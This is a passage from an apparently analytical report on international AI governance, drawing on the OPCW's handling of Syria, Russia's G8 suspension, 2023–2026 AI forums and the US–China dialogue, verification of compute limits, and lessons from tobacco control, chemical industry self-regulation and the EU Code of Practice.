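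Russia ended that investigation with its veto in the UN Security Council. It had no veto in the OPCW, whose members can decide by a two-thirds vote. In 2018 the members gave OPCW staff the power to say who was responsible for attacks. In 2020 a new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, but Syria didn't.

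In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's rights, including its vote, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The motion won 85 percent of the votes cast for or against, but if abstentions had counted, its share would have been 64 percent and it would have failed. The OPCW had never before punished a member in this way, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria still had to accept inspections and destroy its weapons.

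The suspension doesn't seem to have changed the government's behaviour. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* quotes the new government's envoy, who said that Bashar al-Assad's forces used chemical weapons for 12 years and that the last documented incident was on 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell. The envoy's government has an interest in blaming its predecessor, but it also opened sites that Assad had hidden. In May 2026, the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria.

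The suspension was to last until the OPCW's head reported that Syria had completed a list of measures, according to *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025). On 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported. At the same session it approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons, so the members rewarded cooperation before the work was finished. In November 2026 the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's continuing cooperation, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report from the Syrian state news agency.

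Admitting Syria to the Chemical Weapons Convention probably left outsiders better off, even though it cheated. They removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country in the middle of a civil war and gained samples that later helped to identify an attacker. In return, Assad avoided air strikes in 2013, and he secretly kept some of his weapons. But Syria joined only because of a military threat, and no convener of AI talks could make a similar threat against a major power.

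### Russia and the G8

Russia became a full member of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, in 1998. The other seven hoped that membership would encourage its political and economic reforms. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, they suspended its participation and moved that year's summit from Sochi to Brussels. They needed no formal vote because the group has no charter. Russia had broken commitments it made outside the G8, such as its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. In 2017, Russia said it had left for good.

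Losing its G8 seat didn't make Russia return Crimea or stop it from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It still had a seat in the G20 and a veto in the UN Security Council. The other seven members lost little information, since the G8 had no inspectors. Russia's membership had also brought some practical cooperation, with G8 countries helping from 2002 to pay for dismantling Russian nuclear submarines and destroying chemical weapons, but much of that work was complete by 2014.

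Suspending Russia from the G8 let the other seven members act against it as a group. They coordinated sanctions and, in December 2022, capped the price of Russian oil, which Russia could have obstructed from inside the group. The suspension also didn't end cooperation elsewhere. For three months afterward, Russia and the United States continued to support the removal of Syria's chemical weapons through the OPCW.

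### Choosing a response

A forum can help a member that breaks a rule, expose the breach, suspend some of the member's rights or expel it.

| Response | When it fits | What the forum needs in advance | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | The member misread the rule or can't carry it out | Money, technical staff and a body that interprets the rules | It rewards a deliberate cheat |
| Exposure | The member denies the breach and cares about its reputation | A right to inspect and publish findings | It reveals how the others found out |
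| Suspension | The breach is deliberate and the member values its rights | A vote that the member's allies can't block, and conditions for return | The member leaves |
| Expulsion | The member uses its seat to harm or obstruct the others | Duties that continue after membership ends | Inspectors lose access |

The United States exposed a Soviet breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft. American officials raised the matter for years and linked it to progress on new arms agreements, but they never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

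The Soviet Union had earlier built radars up to 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States had not reacted. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to go further at Krasnoyarsk. A forum therefore has reason to question small or doubtful breaches early, when a request for an explanation may be enough.

A forum also needs to decide in advance who can impose a penalty. Under general treaty law, if a member seriously breaches a treaty, the others can suspend it with that member only if they all agree, so a single ally could protect the cheat. The OPCW could suspend Syria because its treaty allowed members to do so by a two-thirds vote.

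If a forum takes away a cheating member's vote but keeps its obligations in place, as the OPCW did, inspections can continue. The forum should also make the conditions for return clear. Sinn Féin and the Ulster Democratic Party returned to Northern Ireland's talks within weeks, partly because the governments had left that possibility open.

North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why some duties may need to continue after a member leaves. An AI agreement could require a departing member to return any chips it received under the agreement and to accept inspections for several years afterwards. The remaining members would find this hard to enforce, but a departing member that refused would at least be breaking a clear rule.

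To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain. Suppose a developer gains 10 units by secretly exceeding a limit and keeps that gain even if caught. A penalty slightly above 11 is enough if inspectors would catch the developer nine times in ten, but it has to exceed 100 if they would do so only one time in ten. Forums that can't impose large penalties on powerful members therefore depend heavily on inspection.

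### What outsiders can verify about AI development

Inspectors have to check both that a member's declaration is accurate and that it leaves nothing out. In Syria they could count and destroy the weapons the government declared, but they didn't find many of the hidden ones until a new government let them in. Inspectors checking AI development would have the same difficulty finding what a member hadn't declared.

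| Subject of a rule | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Location and approximate size, from satellite images, building permits and power supply |
| Number of advanced chips in a country | A rough estimate, because of smuggling |
| What the chips in a declared data centre are doing | Very little without the owner's cooperation |
| What a model can do | Testers with access can show that it has an ability, but not that it lacks one |
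| Copies of a model's weights | Almost nothing, since a copy fits on a few storage drives |
| New training methods | Almost nothing, unless an insider reports them |

A large training run is hard to hide. California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 100,000 of them running at a third of their top speed would take about five weeks to reach that threshold. They would use around 140 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take almost two years, and the model might be out of date by then.

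But a government that spread its chips over many ordinary data centres might escape notice. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by enough for 13 such runs at once. Counting chips can therefore support a limit only if governments record who buys them from the start, which they have not done for millions of chips already in use.

Checking what chips do is harder, because training a model and running one for customers use the same equipment, and owners don't want inspectors to see their code or their customers' data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually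 combine these methods to check compliance with some confidence, but many of the devices still have to be built or tested against attempts to cheat.

Other 2025 proposals go further. One would seal a secure processor in with each chip so that the chip itself enforces the agreed rules, but this would do nothing about chips made without one. The draft treaty on preventing artificial superintelligence would bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored sites. That would make hidden projects much harder, but inspectors would have to find equipment that fits in a small room.

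Until such methods work, a forum can choose rules that outsiders can check. Governments did this with oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but nobody could measure this in mid-ocean. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Similarly, an AI forum might require developers to train large models only at registered sites with approved monitoring equipment. Inspectors could then treat any large unregistered site as a breach without proving what happened inside it.

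An agreement also needs a rule for suspicious sites that a member won't open. In 1993 the IAEA had strong evidence about North Korea's two waste sites but no way to get in. If failing to admit inspectors within a fixed number of days is itself a breach, the other members can respond without first proving what the site contains. Rivals could use repeated inspections to spy on a member's companies, so the agreement could limit each member to a few requests a year and use inspectors from uninvolved countries.

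## Rival states in AI forums, 2023 to 2026

Governments have had few chances to cheat on international AI rules because most of the texts they have agreed to since 2023 are voluntary and provide for no inspections. The forums offer better evidence on which governments join, which weaken a text before accepting it, and which stay away than on which cheat.

The table covers the main forums up to early December 2026. REAIM is a series of meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, and WAICO is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

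| Forum | Who takes part | Who is missing | How it decides | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Governments the host invites, with companies and researchers | Varies with the host; Russia was not at Bletchley | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declarations and a scientific report |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Ten founders, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU | China | Informal agreement | Joint tests of AI models |
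| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | China, Russia, India | Consensus | Code of conduct for developers |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 46 European states, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it | China, Russia | Consensus in practice; observers had no vote | Binding framework treaty |
| REAIM meetings, 2023 to 2026 | 85 states at the latest | Russia, which the first host did not invite | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Three voluntary texts |
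| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | All 193 UN members | Nobody, but the United States sent a working-level official | Co-chairs summarise the discussion | One session, with another due in May 2027 |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | 40 experts | Governments have no seats | General Assembly appoints the experts | First report |
| WAICO, 2026 | 29 signatories | The United States | Each government chooses whether to sign | Founding agreement |
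| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Two governments | Everyone else | Both must agree | Plan for an incident channel |

At the summits and the REAIM meetings, the host circulates a text and each government decides whether to sign. Unlike under a consensus rule, one government's refusal doesn't stop the others from adopting the text. But a reluctant state can still weaken the text if the host wants its signature badly enough.

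### The likely obstructer has changed

In 2023 the argument over Bletchley was about whether to trust China. By 2026 the United States was the government more likely to refuse.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Bletchley agreement on testing models, November 2023 | Accepted | Did not sign |
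| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Accepted | Did not sign |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Accepted | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Accepted |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN panel appointments, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted for |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Accepted | Accepted |

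Through 2024, the United States accepted all five texts and China accepted two. In 2025 and 2026, China accepted three of four and the United States accepted one. This count gives a declaration of good intentions the same weight as a testing agreement, so it measures willingness to sign but is weak evidence of restraint.

The main cause was Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. About 60 governments and organisations signed the summit's statement without the United States. Britain also refused to sign, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. A count of refusals would therefore group Britain, which wanted more from the text, with the United States, which wanted less.

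A forum designed in 2023 to contain Chinese obstruction would have been badly prepared for 2025. A forum designed now to contain American obstruction could be badly prepared after a future American election. This is a reason to write terms of entry that apply to any government, as the Mitchell Principles applied to any party in Northern Ireland.

### What the two governments want

On 19 November 2026, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He said the United States would not allow regulation that would "control and stifle" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI.

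The administration also prefers voluntary arrangements at home. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release and rules out any mandatory licence (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the American lead in AI a safety measure in itself because he sees it as the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

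China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether direct talks with Washington meant China had moved towards the American model. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted a "fair and equitable" global system and was also willing to talk to the United States, according to *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) in Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. President Xi Jinping has called for shared rules and technical standards and for AI to remain under human control.

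These positions leave more room for agreement than the signatures suggest. The United States objects more to international bodies than to discussing safety, since it has agreed to discuss testing and accidents directly with China. China has mostly declined to sign texts that American allies drafted. The REAIM blueprint it didn't sign in September 2024 called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's refusal to sign the blueprint therefore didn't mean that it rejected the principle. It may have disliked other clauses, or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

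### What followed from China's seat at Bletchley

Inviting China to the Bletchley summit did not cause the damage critics feared, but it achieved little of what supporters hoped for. China signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, so its presence didn't keep that subject out of the text. It also nominated an expert to the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, a research review that the summit commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. The US government was the one that declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

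Attending the Bletchley summit didn't lead China to accept more demanding commitments. At Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to help identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, for instance because the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Supporters of inclusion could credit Bletchley for the agreement, but the two leaders might have reached it anyway.

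The later summits only loosely fit the warning that broader agreements tend to be shallower. The Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not join, was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris statement had about twice as many signatories and set no thresholds. The New Delhi declaration had 88 signatories, including the United States and China, and contained only voluntary undertakings. But the hosts had also changed. France wanted to attract investment in AI, and India wanted to spread its benefits to poorer countries, so both might have produced general texts even with far fewer participants.

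### The US–China dialogue

The US-China talks in Geneva in 2024 had no second round before Biden left office. The next official AI dialogue took place in September 2026, more than two years after Geneva, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

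Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the working-level arrangements could make relations more stable.

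On 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

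Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of major military operations. A rule for every decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule for major operations might cover only the order to attack.

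China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement, but it does report that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control of the technology. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military commitment would work. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions a separate November session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. The November round therefore seems to have produced a statement of principle, known mainly from one side's account, and no new mechanisms.

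The dialogue is still useful evidence on whether rivals can cooperate on a common interest despite their other disputes. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China didn't cancel the meeting, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. This supports Robert Trager's 2023 comparison with the nuclear talks of 1968. But in July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the AI dialogue too, and an incident channel might matter most during a crisis over Taiwan. Xi also raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, urging the United States to avoid major disruption to relations.

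The AI dialogue began within trade consultations, so the same officials could in principle exchange concessions on chips or tariffs for safety commitments. But if the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks could collapse too, and in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. Chips may also be a weaker incentive than before. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own.

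Bessent's department also has a leading role in the American scheme for access to models before release. Having one department handle both the foreign talks and the companies could help with the problem of delegates who can't speak for the people they need to bind. But the scheme is voluntary, so the Treasury can't promise China that any American developer's models will be tested.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. The gap of more than two years after the Geneva talks shows how easily a change of government can break such a habit. The modest progress in 2026 supports including a rival in a forum, but that forum had only two members, so the progress doesn't support including every government.

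### How the Council of Europe convention changed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council invited 11 non-member states to take part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The United States, an observer at the Council, had no vote.

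A January 2023 draft of the treaty covered the development and use of AI by both public authorities and private companies. According to press reports, the American delegation wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend it to companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered. The United States had also persuaded the others to draft the treaty in a closed group of states, which excluded the campaign groups that had been following the talks.

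The final text, adopted in May 2024, applies the treaty's duties in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare which it has chosen, and it can change its declaration at any time. A government could therefore argue that voluntary company pledges are enough.

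The treaty also exempts national defence, lets states exclude activities that protect national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. It therefore doesn't cover much of the frontier AI work that worries people. The EU's data protection supervisor called the draft a missed opportunity in March 2024.

This is the clearest case of hollowing out among the AI forums, because successive drafts show a clause getting weaker in the direction the United States had asked for. The United States had a seat without a vote, but this didn't protect the text, because the European negotiators wanted the signature of the country with the most important AI companies.

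The damage was uneven. The clause on companies lets members take on different duties, as in Gilligan's model. The EU already regulates companies through its AI Act, so its 27 members lose little. But the looser option is open to every party, not only the United States. A European government outside the EU that would have accepted strict duties for companies in order to join no longer has to.

As the Europeans had wanted, the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, along with Britain, Israel and the EU. Trump took office four months later. The country has not ratified the convention, and looks unlikely to under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. The concession made to Washington remains in the text for everyone else, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty.

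Negotiators could guard against this by making concessions depend on ratification. For example, the looser option for companies could have expired if the states that asked for it had not ratified within three years. The United States might have refused to sign on those terms, but the other states would then have learned how much its support was worth before making the concession.

### Going ahead without a great power

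In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel, whose creation by consensus in the General Assembly it had not blocked six months earlier. The vote was the simplest test of what happens when a great power refuses to cooperate. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's role.

The panel started work anyway and presented its first report in July. Two of its 40 members are American academics serving as individuals, so the panel has American expertise despite the government's refusal to support it. But the US government could make the panel's work harder. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Much of the evidence on the most advanced models is therefore held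 by companies that the US government could encourage to share it or discourage from doing so.

The network of AI safety institutes is the best example of useful work without China. Its ten founders, nine countries and the EU, met in San Francisco in November 2024 and separately tested the same model to see how much differences in method changed the results. Members can also test many Chinese models without permission because the developers publish the weights, and the American institute tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. China's absence would matter more if its leading companies stopped publishing their models.

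Leaving out a rival didn't protect the network from changes among its own members. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American institute in June 2025, and the network dropped it from its own name that December. G7 members agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 and updated the related reporting system in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June 2026 summit at Évian didn't mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both groups were small and like-minded, as Downs and colleagues would recommend, yet both lost some ambition when one important member changed its position.

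The REAIM meetings lost the endorsement of their two most powerful participants, first China and then the United States. More than 60 countries, including both, endorsed the call to action in 2023. About the same number endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

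The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the difficulty at A Coruña a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. That would explain why support fell as the texts became more detailed, though the change of government in Washington explains the American refusal at least as well. The 35 endorsements may influence how those countries buy and use military AI, but they do little to restrain the two governments with the most computing power. The talks on autonomous weapons have had the same problem under a stricter decision rule.

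### Rival clubs

A great power that dislikes the existing forums can also build its own. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that autumn's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation and plan to base it in Shanghai.

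China may have built WAICO partly because Western governments had shut it out of the G7 process and the network of safety institutes, as Li's remark suggests. But China also had a motive of its own, since leading an organisation brings influence that a seat in somebody else's doesn't. Unlike spoilers outside the peace processes in Angola and Cambodia, who could only fight or wait, China can offer other governments an alternative.

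The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to work on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Panama, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. In a separate text on AI opportunities, the United States and 34 other countries supported an approach that favours growth.

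China offers cooperation on technology, the United States offers secure supplies, and a government can join either group without accepting safety rules. This weakens the case for using a club to bring in holdouts, which Nordhaus modelled with only one club. In the earlier example of ten states, six members could impose a loss of 3 on an outsider that saved 2.5 by staying out. If a rival club gave that outsider benefits worth 1, its loss would fall to 2, less than the 2.5 it saved, and it would stay out. A safety agreement that relied on chips or market access could face this problem with any country that both Washington and Beijing wanted as a partner.

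Agreement is still possible despite the two clubs. The governments that lead them have opened a dialogue, which Guo presented as compatible with China's support for the UN. But each club gives its leader something to lose by accepting the other's rules, and gives smaller countries a reason to bargain with both.

### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

On 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It brought together all 193 member states, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include every member state.

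Supporters of a universal forum usually argue that rules have more authority when everyone they affect has had a say. Critics usually reply that 193 governments will agree on very little. The Geneva session can't settle this argument because the General Assembly had asked the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, to summarise the discussion rather than produce a negotiated text. No government had to accept anything, so none had a reason to obstruct.

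The designers had avoided the most divisive subjects by limiting both the dialogue and the panel to non-military AI, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used his opening speech to call again for controls on autonomous weapons. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their decision probably makes the panel harder for any government to attack, but it leaves the difficult choices to the dialogue, which has not yet tried to make them.

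The main speakers each avoided the question of limits. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres asked for a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries, and renewable energy for all data centres by 2030.

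Universal membership changed the agenda. Before the session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions needed to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A forum limited to states with frontier developers would probably have had different priorities. Most governments have no such developers, so it is reasonable that their main concern is whether they will have access to the technology at all.

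That difference makes a bargain possible. Countries with advanced AI could offer computing power and training to governments that accept rules on dangerous uses, following the model of the Montreal Protocol's fund. But the fund's recipients used the chemicals that the treaty restricted, while most governments in Geneva have little frontier development to give up. Such a bargain would therefore do more to spread good practice and prevent leakage than to restrain the countries leading in AI. It would also have to compete with what China and the United States offer through their own clubs.

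Experts and officials were cautiously positive about the session when they discussed it later that month at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of meetings on AI policy. Some saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the discussion had stayed abstract. They also noted that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue is due to meet only once more.

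In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI without a vote, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on capacity-building. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. Universal membership did not prevent these nonbinding agreements, and the shift in American policy since then probably affects the prospects for agreement more than the number of states does.

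The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be a harder test. Governments are supposed to hold consultations to reach common understandings about priorities for AI governance. They will then have a text to negotiate, and the United States will have to shape it, vote against it or ignore it. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States, which sent one adviser to Geneva, could limit what the others can say.

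## AI companies that refuse or weaken commitments

Governments can bind an industry by law without its consent, although they often prefer to have it. They decided to keep tobacco companies out of tobacco policy-making. The American chemical industry, by contrast, brought every member of its trade association into a safety programme and penalised none of them.

### Keeping the tobacco industry out

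The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Tobacco companies don't sign the treaty or get observer seats at its meetings.

Governments had reasons for this distrust. In 1954 American cigarette makers promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate closely with public health officials. Documents that emerged from lawsuits in the 1990s showed that the companies had spent the following decades disputing evidence they privately accepted. In 2000 an expert committee reported that tobacco companies had tried to undermine the WHO, partly through consultants who hid their links to the industry. A year later, while governments were negotiating the treaty, three of the largest companies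 published voluntary marketing standards.

In 2008 the members of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control agreed on guidelines for Article 5.3, based on the principle that the tobacco industry and public health have a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, officials should meet companies only when necessary to regulate them, and should do so openly. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry, draft laws from it, and voluntary codes that it offers as a substitute for legislation. They should still require companies to hand over information about their products and sales.

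Evidence of the effect of Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is limited. Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that governments had followed its guidelines only partly and unevenly. In 2015 the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission because most of its departments didn't publish their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. Excluding the industry didn't end its lobbying. In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International that described a campaign to influence the governments attending treaty meetings, for example by encouraging them to send officials from ministries other than health.

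Hoffman and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2019 that world cigarette consumption had fallen no faster after governments adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003 than before. The study tested the whole treaty, so it can't show the effect of Article 5.3. The treaty's advertising rule is better evidence for the article's logic. It requires members to ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow, a requirement the companies had hoped to prevent by setting their own standards.

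The case for excluding AI companies is weaker than the case for excluding tobacco companies. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas many uses of AI are beneficial, and an AI company would suffer too if its model caused a disaster. But the companies' interests conflict with the public's on some subjects, especially how fast to develop AI.

### Admitting every chemical company

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada. Every member had to join the programme, which had general principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Members reported on their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that fell short.

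King and Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, some in the programme and some outside it. American plants must report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government, and King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with what was typical for a plant of its size in the same industry, so a company couldn't look cleaner just by producing less.

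Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and improved more slowly. The whole industry was becoming cleaner during these years, so an association that looked only at its members' falling emissions would have thought the programme was a success.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Members benefited from the programme's reputation whatever they did, so a polluting company had a strong reason to belong and little reason to change. The comparison doesn't support the idea that membership alone would improve such companies. It also can't prove that joining slowed any company's improvement, because dirtier companies chose to join the association and may have had older plants.

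Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later tried to correct for this self-selection. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it, but in a separate study they found that it cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an accident can damage the company's own plant and injure its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies might police themselves fairly well against failures that embarrass them or drive away customers, but poorly against risks that mostly fall on other people.

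The association eventually required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, but that was well over a decade after the programme began.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to show them how to comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only the most capable models. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts after consulting about a thousand participants, including the companies.

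Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The leading Chinese developers didn't sign either.

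The drafters had already softened the Code before Meta refused to sign it. For example, an early version would have made companies assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but a later draft made that optional. Meta's refusal is another case in which a concession failed to win a signature. The refusal did less damage than the American refusals to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and the Council of Europe convention, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code.

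Refusing to sign is not a breach, so the Commission can't punish a company for it. But a non-signer has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has said that it expects non-signers to explain how their measures compare with the Code and that they may receive more requests for information. If the Commission fines a company, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. A signer therefore gets a simpler path to compliance and possibly a smaller fine.

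Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents about these models, test them, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, non-signers have mainly faced this heavier burden of proof. Four months is too short to judge whether it will become a real penalty, since the Commission must investigate a company and give it a hearing before fining it. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

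This resembles Nordhaus's climate club, except that a company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties as one that signs. The arrangement works only because a law backs it and companies want to sell to Europeans.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments

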